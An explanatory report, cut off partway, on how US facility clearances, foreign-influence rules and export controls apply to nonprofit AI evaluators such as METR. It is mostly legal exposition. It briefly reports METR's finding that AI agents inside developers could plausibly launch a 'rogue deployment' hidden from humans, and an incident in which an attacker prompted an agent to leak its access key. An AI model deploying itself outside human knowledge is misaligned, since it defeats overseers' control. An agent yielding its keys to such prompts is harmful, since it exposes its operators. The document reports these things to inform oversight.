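# Facility clearances and foreign-influence rules for nonprofit AI evaluation organizations

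## What facility clearances and foreign-influence rules are, and which AI evaluators they affect

A facility clearance is a finding by the United States government that an organization is eligible for access to classified information up to a certain level. It applies to the organization, not to a building, and the regulations also call it an entity eligibility determination. A personnel clearance is the same kind of finding about one person. An outside organization that tests AI models needs both kinds of clearance if its staff must see classified information to do the work. The government will refuse a facility clearance to an organization that is under too much foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI).

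These rules were developed for defense contractors and their foreign investors. They now also matter to AI evaluators, the outside organizations that test models or review a developer's safety claims. Some dangerous abilities, most clearly the ability to help build a nuclear weapon, are hard to test for without classified information. Several of the best-known evaluators are nonprofits, which have no investors and rely largely on donations, some from abroad.

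### Government secrets and company secrets

The federal regulation *§ 117.3 Acronyms and Definitions* (eCFR) defines classified information as information that the government has determined, under an executive order (currently 13526) or the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, must be protected from disclosure in the interest of national security. The executive order sets three levels based on the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Only government officials with written authority may make the initial decision to classify information, so AI companies and evaluators cannot make it, even for alarming test results.

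An evaluator can produce a classified document by paraphrasing or building on classified material. Anyone who does this must carry the material's markings over into the new text, a step the regulations call derivative classification. For example, if an agency supplied a classified list of steps that a model must not explain, a report that restated those steps would also be classified.

The Atomic Energy Act adds a separate category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (essentially bomb-usable uranium and plutonium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. Tests of a model's knowledge of nuclear weapon design are the AI evaluations that come closest to this category.

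Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is a tier below classified information. It is information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses on its behalf, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. Personal records and unpublished technical data are common examples. Recipients must follow handling rules, but they do not need a facility clearance. The eCFR definition excludes information that a private organization keeps in its own systems if that information did not come from an agency or from someone acting for one.

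Because of that limit, most of what AI evaluators see today falls outside both government categories. A developer's unreleased models, training records and internal safety tests are company secrets, and the company decides who sees them and on what terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for showing some material to evaluators but not to the public: malicious actors could use part of it, and part is commercially sensitive.

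Company secrecy can still tightly restrict what an evaluator publishes. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers." A facility clearance would not have changed this, because it gives an evaluator no right to a company's secrets. Nor does an invitation from a company give an evaluator any right to government secrets.

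### Why the organization needs a clearance as well as its people

The National Industrial Security Program, based on Executive Order 12829, is the system for sharing classified information with private bodies. Its operating rules are in eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which is Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations and is called the NISPOM rule here. Despite the program's name, the rule applies to any non-government entity to which an agency gives classified access, including educational and commercial ones, and it counts a grant that requires such access as a "classified contract." A nonprofit with such a grant is therefore subject to the same rule as a defense contractor.

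An evaluator cannot itself take on classified work just by employing a few people who already hold personnel clearances. Under the NISPOM rule, eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, neither a contractor nor its employees may have access until the government has determined that the organization is eligible.

The government vets organizations as well as individual scientists because managers and directors, rather than the scientists, choose the computer network, hire the security officer and decide who joins a project. A manager who answers to a foreign government could expose secrets without opening a classified file. The government therefore looks at the organization's legal standing, its record of lawful conduct, its foreign ties and its leaders, some of whom (the "key management personnel") must hold clearances themselves. To keep classified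 papers on its own premises, the organization needs a separate approval in addition to the facility clearance. A cleared evaluator without that approval would have to do its classified work at a government site or at another contractor's.

Five agencies run the program, each for its own information and contractors: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles the Defense Department's share and also serves many civilian agencies by agreement. According to DCSA's *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI*, the agency processes and issues facility clearances and monitors whether holders remain eligible, and both companies and academic institutions may hold clearances.

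The Department of Energy matters to AI evaluators whose work involves Restricted Data. It grants its own personnel authorizations, known as Q and L. A Q covers Restricted Data up to Top Secret, while an L covers Restricted Data only at the Confidential level, plus some other material up to Secret. If DCSA proposes to clear a foreign-owned organization under a special security agreement, which leaves the foreign owner a minority voice on the board, the organization cannot see Restricted Data unless the Department of Energy agrees.

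### Foreign ownership, control or influence

The eCFR's *§ 2004.34 Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* contains the government-wide definition. A US organization is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations in a way that could lead to unauthorized access to classified information or harm the performance of classified work. The power may be direct or indirect, and it counts even if the foreign interest has never used it. It may come from owning securities, from a contract or similar arrangement, or from the ability to influence the choice of even one member of the governing board.

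The term "foreign interest" covers foreign governments and their representatives, any legal entity organized under the laws of another country, and any person who is not a citizen or national of the United States. A foreign citizen with U.S. permanent residence is therefore a foreign interest.

The regulation expressly lists boards of trustees among the bodies whose membership a foreign interest might influence, so a charity could come under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) even though it has no shares for a foreigner to buy. For example, a grant agreement that let a foreign foundation choose a trustee or veto a line of research could put a charity under FOCI, even if the foundation never used that power.

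In the Department of Energy's contracting rules, *904.7101 Definitions* similarly includes power over the appointment of an organization's regents and trustees in its test for control by a foreign government. Universities and charities have these offices far more often than companies do.

In the NISPOM rule, the sentence about exercising the power refers to "the foreign government," while the government-wide regulation refers to "the foreign interest." An evaluator would be unwise to rely on a literal reading of the narrower wording to exclude a private foreign donor, because the NISPOM rule defines foreign interests to include private persons and DCSA describes FOCI as the power of any foreign interest, whether or not it is exercised.

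Under both texts, a first-time applicant found to be under FOCI is ineligible until it has put measures in place that satisfy the government, a process called mitigation. Foreign money does not by itself meet the definition of FOCI, because a donor can give to a charity without directing what it does. But the government treats money as a possible source of leverage. An applicant must declare its foreign ties on a form, the SF-328, and the regulations' remedies include reducing foreign income and showing that the organization could survive without it.

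The rules above apply to classified work, but section 847 of the defense authorization act for 2020 extends FOCI review to unclassified defense contracts. In May 2024, the Defense Department instructed its agencies to comply, according to a note that year from the law firm Wiley, *New DOD Rules on Contractor Reporting and Mitigating Foreign Ownership*. The department proposed the corresponding contract rule on May 7, 2026, and CODSIA (2026), a council of defense and space industry associations, filed comments on it in July. An evaluator that handles no classified documents could therefore still face questions about its donors if it sells its services to the Pentagon.

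### The evaluators and what they get to see

The rules are awkward for AI evaluators such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them. It is funded mainly by donations, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Most of the donors it names are American, but they also include the UK government's AI Security Institute and Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. None of these ties shows that anyone abroad can direct METR's work, but a clearance application would reveal ties of this kind.

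Other evaluators differ in form and in country:

- **Other nonprofits.** SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems, are both American.
- **University groups.** These have no separate legal existence as a rule, so the question of a clearance falls on the university.
- **FFRDCs,** or federally funded research and development centers. A nonprofit, university or company runs each one under a long-term agreement with a government agency. RAND and MITRE, both US nonprofits, run several, and they have handled classified work for decades.
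- **For-profit testers.** Booz Allen, a US defense contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Goodfire is an American start-up that studies the inner workings of models. Accenture, whose parent company is Irish, works through its AI business Faculty, which began in London. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.
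- **Government institutes,** such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. As parts of their governments they need no facility clearance under the industrial program.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, does not fit neatly into any of these groups. It started in London and now offers a monitoring product alongside its research. Its eligibility for a clearance would depend on which legal entity applied, since the NISPOM rule accepts only entities organized under US or recognized tribal law and located in the United States or its territories. A British entity would be ineligible regardless of its donors.

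Developers give these bodies equally varied levels of access. The most limited is an interface much like the one paying customers use. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that researchers often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage caps. The next level is early access to a finished model shortly before release, which was the usual arrangement until recently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that this comes too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before release, and because much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures.

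Some evaluators have had more access to AI companies' systems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six people and that the company would have no veto over their conclusions.

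OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access," and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR judged the pilot much more restrictive than that in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). All these arrangements are agreements between an evaluator and a company. However much access they give, they do not require a facility clearance unless the work also involves classified government information.

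The field's arguments about trust have mostly concerned frontier AI developers. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum asks that no frontier developer own or govern an embedded evaluator, or make its pay depend on its findings. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing groups too close to the leading developers. FOCI rules test independence from foreign interests. The two kinds of independence can conflict, because an evaluator that turns down developers' money has to find other donors, and some of the willing ones are abroad.

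The example evaluator is a fictional US charity with $20 million in yearly revenue, $3 million of it from foreign sources. One of its five directors is a foreign citizen, and its chief executive is a Dutch citizen who is a US permanent resident. Being a nonprofit does not disqualify it, because the eCFR definition of an entity includes associations, institutions and other organizations with any legitimate undertaking. Can the government grant it a facility clearance, and does who funds and leads it determine the answer?

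## Deciding whether an evaluation needs a facility clearance

The example evaluator should find out whether its work needs a facility clearance before it checks whether it could get one. The need for a clearance depends on what information its staff would have to see, not on how dangerous the model is. A test of whether a model can break into a hospital's network requires no clearance if the evaluator wrote it from public material, but a test of a much less dangerous capability requires one if it includes even a single classified question from an agency.

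The evaluator can put the questions below to whoever commissions the work, starting with the one about the strictest rules. More than one answer can be yes, since a single project may involve classified files, export-controlled technology and a company's secrets. The evaluator must then follow every set of rules that applies.

| Question about the work | What a "yes" requires |
|---|---|
| Is any input, test, result or work site classified? | A facility clearance for the organization and a personnel clearance for each person with access |
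| Is any of it Restricted Data about nuclear weapons or materials? | The same, usually with the Energy Department's own Q or L authorizations for staff |
| Is any of it controlled unclassified information? | No clearance, but the agency's handling and computer-security rules apply and may exclude foreign citizens |
| Do export controls cover any of it? | No clearance, but some foreign staff may need a government license before they see it |
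| Is it only a company's secret? | No clearance; the contract with the company sets the terms |

### What each answer means in practice

Under the NISPOM rule, an evaluation needs a facility clearance if the evaluator would have access to classified information. An agency may supply classified material as an input, such as an intelligence report on how a hostile state writes malware. The test may be classified even if the model is sold to the public, and the scores may be classified if they reveal what the test contains. Working at a particular site requires a clearance only if staff would see classified material there, so entering a government building for an unclassified meeting does not require one. If the need for a clearance is unclear, the evaluator should get the agency's answer in writing.

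Results that an evaluator reaches on its own usually can't be classified. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. Suppose the example evaluator tests a model for a private developer, using its own questions, and finds that the model can plan a devastating cyberattack. That finding is unclassified, even though it is alarming. If an agency had commissioned the same test, an official could have classified the result.

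Nuclear weapon data is an exception. The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data isn't limited to government information, and the Energy Department reads it as covering data that private people work out for themselves. In 1979 the government used the Act to obtain a court order stopping *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, even though the author had worked from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided how far the Act reaches. An evaluator that hired retired weapons physicists to write questions on bomb design, or that stored a model's detailed answers, could therefore be subject to the Act even without a government contract. It would be prudent to consult the Energy Department before writing the questions.

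Controlled unclassified information comes with lighter conditions. Agencies generally require outside organizations to protect it under a computer-security standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Special Publication 800-171. An agency can also mark it as closed to non-US citizens. The example evaluator's Dutch chief executive might then have to stay out of a project even though it involved no classified information.

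### How nonprofits test unreleased models today

Most pre-release testing by nonprofits falls in the last row of the table and has relied on contracts with developers and the evaluators' own security controls. For the work described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to models and nonpublic information, such as how they used the models internally. METR concluded from this that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," a set of agents running without human knowledge. An evaluator can therefore reach serious conclusions about risk without a government agency granting it access.

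Developers have also begun to publicly promise outside review. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic looks for evaluators with expertise, including knowledge of how evaluations can go wrong, and independence, which rules out owning equity in the company under review.

METR has published more than most evaluators about how it protects what companies show it. In a security update of August 2026, METR (2026) sorted its data into four categories, from least to most sensitive:

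- **Published data,** such as evaluation results and transcripts that anyone can read.
- **Generic model access.** This covers unpublished results that involve only public models, together with the digital keys that METR uses to run those models.
- **Sensitive model access.** This covers results and outputs from private models, and models' hidden reasoning. It also includes the keys that unlock private models or models without their usual safeguards.
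- **Highly sensitive information** about a company's business or technology, such as model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

METR puts models "with government restrictions on access" in the third category, alongside other private models. The government can limit who uses a model without classifying anything about it, and METR handles that case with the ordinary barriers in its published scheme.

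Those barriers keep the two upper categories away from staff who do not need them. METR reported that, as of February 2026, it used six confidentiality levels, shown as prefixes on its documents and chat channels. Only the researchers on an evaluation can generate or read the model's outputs. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda," even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. They also work from a secret copy of the analysis code. METR checks new employees' backgrounds and references, then has them practice deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. Staff keep a log of slips and near misses.

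METR restricts most services to approved devices and limits which programs can run on staff computers. It collects activity logs in one place to look for signs of intrusion, and it commissions security tests and audits at least once a year. These measures contributed to its SOC 2 Type I certification. SOC 2 is the American accounting profession's standard for auditing how an organization protects data. A Type I report assesses whether the controls are well designed on a particular date, while a Type II report also tests whether they worked over a period of months. Neither report involves a government judgment about the organization's donors or directors.

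The August update also described two security incidents. In March 2026, a METR researcher who had no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had built the application with AI, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server, prompted an agent to reveal its access key, and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of credits for public models. METR missed the theft partly because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing, and partly because the models' developer had provided the credits for free.

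In May, attackers who may have been seeking access to frontier models probed METR's public systems for weak points. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database query tool. The database was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive model outputs. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it for a reward. The attackers had also briefly probed this tool, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken any nonpublic data.

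The barriers seem to have worked in March, since the stolen key gave access only to public models. They partly failed in May because sensitive data was in a place where METR did not expect it. METR itself concluded, with its security consultant Calif, that nothing sensitive leaked. It has since separated its public applications from its internal systems, hired a security lead and set up monitoring for unusual use of keys.

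METR informed the affected developer in March and later told the public. A cleared contractor that had a similar lapse with classified files would have to report any loss or suspected compromise to the government. METR's access rules sort staff by project and contain no citizenship requirement, whereas a facility clearance would bring citizenship and foreign ties into the decision.

### Executive Order 14409 and the classified benchmark

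Frontier model testing now involves classified work on cybersecurity. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to set up a classified method of measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary arrangement for showing models to the government early. The departments are the Treasury, Homeland Security, and the Defense Department (also called the Department of War), which is acting through the National Security Agency (NSA).

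The departments use the classified benchmark to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director makes the designation after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The order does not define a covered model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order also leaves unclear which organizations should do technical work such as developing the benchmark.

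An outside evaluator would need a facility clearance to help write or run the classified parts of the benchmark, but it might not need one just to learn the results. Officials are to share assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate," so they could release an unclassified version. Without a clearance, the example evaluator could still write its own hacking tests and publish the results, but it might not know where the government's threshold lies or whether its tests measure the same abilities as the benchmark.

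Under the voluntary arrangement, a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners," who get it before any general release. The order expressly rules out using section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of models. The proposed FRONTIER Act is separate and would license outside assessors.

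The order subjects the government's access to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access will leak or misuse the model. Because the insider-risk requirement applies to the government's access, it most naturally binds government testers and any contractors they bring in. The order does not specify how to meet it, so an agency could insist on cleared staff or accept background checks and access logs like METR's.

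The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and the Congressional Research Service gives infrastructure companies as its example of likely partners. Section 3 does not require partners to have a clearance. It neither lists independent evaluators as partners nor excludes them.

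### The unpublished framework

On August 3, 2026, the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials had met the deadline and that the tests concern offensive cyber abilities. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework.

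The available detail comes mainly from Axios' reporting on private briefings, which Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court brief by a nonprofit suing for the records, summarizes. By these accounts, the framework applies to closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but it defines neither part of that test clearly. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During a 30-day review, officials from several parts of the government examine the model in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's employees have restricted access to it.

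The limit on employees in that last provision might also shut out embedded evaluators during the final weeks before release, because evaluators such as METR's team at Anthropic have access similar to an employee's. Whether it does would depend on the wording of the framework and of the evaluator's contract.

It is also unclear whether the framework is classified. In August an unnamed White House official indicated to Axios that it was unclassified but that the administration did not intend to publish it. Protect Democracy argued in its brief that the order called for classifying only the benchmarking method. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy requested the records on August 7 and sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Commerce Department and the Treasury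 on September 1.

The suit has produced little information. The first release was 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost entirely redacted. The pages did show that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the correspondence. The two sides then reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

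In a letter of October 30, the government refused to release 30 records, 60 pages in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. Another is a draft executive order that the government identified as the record covering its legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI labs, nearly all emails, that identify trusted partners with approval for early access to a covered model. The government said the partner lists were derived from confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds for withholding in the documents it reviewed.

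For the framework and the partner messages, the government relied partly on Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects only information properly classified under an executive order. This implies that at least some of the material is classified, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The letter's phrase "grave damage to national security" falls between the standards for Secret and Top Secret, so it does not show the classification level.

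If the framework is classified, an evaluator that must read it to take part would need a clearance, even if its own tests use only public material. An evaluator invited by the government to take part should ask how each document is classified before accepting any of them. Approval as a trusted partner would not replace a clearance, since permission to use a model early is different from eligibility to see classified information.

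### Testing by the Commerce and Energy departments

The Commerce Department's testing center began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the center access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service noted that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

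In November 2024 the center set up TRAINS, a task force on national-security testing, with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and other agencies. Through the task force, the center can involve government specialists who already work with classified information. Under Executive Order 14409, however, the center's parent department is only consulted on the classified cyber benchmark, and the NSA's director decides which models are covered.

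Outside organizations can also work with the center on unclassified tests. Scale AI, a for-profit company, built a chemistry benchmark called DualChem with the center under a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets the government and private bodies do joint research. The benchmark has 600 questions with both helpful and harmful uses. Scale has run it on about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous.

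Scale keeps the DualChem questions secret so that models cannot learn the answers in advance. Keeping a test secret for that reason is different from classifying it. The example evaluator would not need a facility clearance for a similar project as long as the agency supplied no classified material.

Testing AI models for nuclear risks is harder to separate from government secrets. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude for these risks in a Top Secret computing environment. The agency and the department's national laboratories later worked with Anthropic on a filter that flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. The agency supplied a list of warning signs in a form that Anthropic's engineers were allowed to use.

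Under this division of labor, an organization can contribute without a clearance. Government specialists compare the model's answers with what they know about weapon design, and the uncleared engineers work from material that the agency has made safe to share. The example evaluator could take the engineers' role, for example by checking whether the filter catches rephrased versions of permitted questions. It would need a facility clearance and staff with access to Restricted Data to take the specialists' role. Most of the national laboratories already have both and are FFRDCs, the kind of center that some proposals would use to assess frontier models.

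### Foreign staff and export controls

An evaluator with no classified work may still have to consider its staff's nationalities. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, cover technical information as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Whether the release requires a license depends on the technology and the country.

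The deemed export rule defines "foreign person" more narrowly than the FOCI rules define "foreign interest", because it excludes lawful permanent residents. The example evaluator's Dutch chief executive is a lawful permanent resident, and so is a foreign interest in a facility clearance review but not a foreign person for deemed exports. A researcher on a temporary work visa would count as foreign under both sets of rules.

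Applying the rule to AI models is harder because "access to a model" can mean several things. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between the model's weights, the dangerous content it might produce, and remote use of the running model. Weights are the billions of numbers that make up a model, and they fit export law most easily because they are the technology itself. But a tester who uses a model over the internet never receives the weights. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreign use of American software that runs on the provider's servers. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access to controlled US technology.

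It is less certain whether the regulations cover model outputs. They define technology to include information necessary for the development or use of a controlled item, and Rozenshtein argued that this could cover some outputs, such as working instructions for a cyberattack. An evaluator that tests for those outputs would have more reason for concern than an ordinary customer. Embedded evaluators may also see technical details of how a company builds its models, so they should ask whether any of that information is controlled.

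On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department tested the limits of this authority by ordering Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including, by Anthropic's account, its own foreign employees. According to Protect Democracy's brief, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein thought the department had probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a particular company immediately and without public comment.

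The dispute was about how dangerous the models were. The administration's side described a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said a tester had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for an undisclosed group of trusted partners, then lifted the controls entirely on June 30. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argued that the order had ended up hurting the people who defend computer systems.

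The episode shows that an unclassified model can become off-limits to foreign staff within hours. The example evaluator would be safer if it could restrict access by nationality on short notice and had enough US staff to continue a test. It is less clear whether such an order would cover its chief executive, a permanent resident. The usual export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, but Anthropic's description of the order refers to "any foreign national," and the government did not publish the legal basis.

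No general export control on model weights appears to be in force as of December 2026. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put certain model weights on the control list, but the Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and did so formally in the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), effective November 19, 2026. The formal rescission covers the regulations that implemented the rule, so it presumably removed the entry for weights too.

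The November rule restricts some remote access to computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licenses for advanced computing equipment in data centers that supply significant capacity to companies headquartered in China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The rule does not target an American evaluator that tests a developer's model on the developer's own servers. An evaluator that receives a copy of the weights should check the current control list and have the developer state the export classification in the contract, because a new letter from the Commerce Department could still restrict that particular model.

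## Finding a sponsor and passing the eligibility test

An organization cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A sponsor must request one on its behalf, according to eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (section 117.9 of the NISPOM rule). The sponsor can be a government contracting activity, which is a part of an agency with broad purchasing authority, or a contractor that already holds a clearance. It can make the request at any stage of a contract or agreement, including bidding, when the organization must see classified information.

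The example evaluator therefore can't get cleared in advance to be ready for future agency work. eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018), the government-wide regulation that agencies follow, makes a small allowance for slow processing. If DCSA cannot finish in time for the competition that prompted the request, the agency may ask DCSA to continue processing the clearance so that the organization qualifies for later classified work. If no classified award follows, DCSA terminates the clearance. DCSA also terminates a clearance when the organization no longer needs access, so an evaluator that ran one classified test and then returned to donor-funded research could expect to lose its clearance.

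### What counts as a legitimate need

The need for access must come from the US government or a foreign government. An evaluator's belief that intelligence reports would improve its tests is not enough, and neither is a developer's request. Helping to write the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 would qualify if an agency asked for the help, as would checking a model's answers against Restricted Data for the Energy Department. The regulations allow a foreign government to act as the contracting activity, so a request could in principle begin with a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

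Sponsors often fail to show a need for classified access. DCSA's *Roadmap to Getting a Facility Clearance/FCL* (2019) lists the lack of an obvious need among the top reasons for rejecting requests, along with solicitations that involve no classified information before the award. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, Jones's guide on a recruitment site for cleared workers, adds that DCSA drops cases in which the contract requires only background checks or entry to a military base. An agency that only wants vetted people around an unreleased model would have to vet them another way.

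The Department of Homeland Security runs a lighter program that shares classified cyber threat information with owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants. An AI evaluator would not normally qualify for it, and eligibility under it does not count as a facility clearance.

### Grants, research agreements and voluntary testing

A nonprofit can be sponsored on the basis of a grant instead of a procurement contract, provided that a federal agency awards the grant and the work requires classified information. The NISPOM rule's "classified contracts" include grants and other agreements that require classified access. In eCFR's *Acronyms and Definitions*, "grant" also covers cooperative agreements, which are like grants except that agency staff take a substantial part in the work.

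The definitions expressly exclude cooperative research and development agreements, like the one Scale AI used for its chemistry benchmark, from the term "cooperative agreement," so they don't count as grants. But the government-wide regulation uses "agreement" to cover any type of arrangement between an agency and an entity, including memoranda of understanding and other documents that set out agreed terms. That is broad enough to include both cooperative research agreements and voluntary testing agreements between an agency and an evaluator.

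The test also does not require the government to pay the evaluator. Under a cooperative research agreement, the government may give its outside partner staff, equipment and facilities, but not funds. An evaluator could therefore be sponsored without taking federal money, which may matter if it wants to stay financially independent of the government.

| Arrangement | Can it support sponsorship? |
|---|---|
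| Procurement contract with an agency | Yes, if the work requires classified access |
| Federal grant or cooperative agreement | Yes, on the same condition |
| Cooperative research and development agreement with a federal laboratory | Yes, on the same condition |
| Voluntary testing agreement between an agency and the evaluator | Yes, on the same condition |
| Subcontract from a cleared contractor for classified government work | Yes, and the contractor can be the sponsor |
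| Voluntary testing agreement between an agency and a developer | Not by itself, because the evaluator is not a party |
| Foundation grant, or a private contract with a developer | No, because no government need lies behind it |

The form described in DCSA's *Submitting a Sponsorship Request* (2020) calls for contract details and, at a minimum, a justification such as a DD Form 254, the Defense Department's standard specification of the classified parts of a contract. The government-wide regulation is more flexible and accepts "equivalent guidance" in place of the DD Form 254. An official who awards research grants may never have written either document, so the evaluator would do well to raise the question early.

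A technical office may also lack the purchasing authority that a sponsor needs. If the Commerce Department's AI testing center wanted to bring in a nonprofit for classified work, the department's contracting officials might have to make the request. DCSA could process it. DCSA serves 35 agencies outside the Defense Department, including Commerce and the Treasury, according to *Industrial Security* (April 2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

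Sponsorship by a cleared contractor may be easier to arrange, since large contractors do it routinely. A firm like Booz Allen could subcontract the model-testing part of a classified project to the example evaluator. The prime contractor's clearance must be at least as high as its subcontractors', even if the subcontractors do all the classified work.

A cleared AI developer could in theory sponsor an evaluator in the same way for work on the developer's government contract, but this would weaken the evaluator's independence. DCSA can end a clearance once the need for access ends, so a developer unhappy with the evaluator's findings could put the clearance at risk by ending the subcontract. An agency can also let an agreement lapse, but it is not the party under evaluation.

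An agency can also ask for a limited clearance that covers one narrowly defined contract or agreement and only that agency's information. The agency must describe a compelling need, explain the reason for the limit and formally accept the risk. This could suit a single evaluation. However, an ordinary limited clearance still requires the organization to meet every other condition, so the example evaluator would still face questions about its foreign director and donors.

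### The nine conditions

To get and keep a clearance, an organization must meet all nine conditions in Section 117.9. The first is that the government needs the organization to have access to classified information.

The second and third conditions are that the organization exists under US, state, territorial or recognized tribal law and is located in the United States or its territories. The example evaluator, an American charity, meets both. A foreign evaluator could set up an American subsidiary, but the government would examine the foreign parent's power over it. A joint venture that exists only by contract is ineligible, so evaluators that wanted to be cleared as a consortium would have to form a company or similar body. A project under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends smaller projects its legal status, would probably have to be cleared through that charity.

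The fourth condition is a record of integrity and lawful conduct in business dealings. The NISPOM rule does not list disqualifying acts. The government-wide regulation describes the condition as a record of compliance with relevant laws, regulations and contracts, so a charity could reasonably expect questions about whether it has broken grant terms or confidentiality agreements.

Under the fifth condition, three officials must hold personnel clearances and must not be barred from government contracts:

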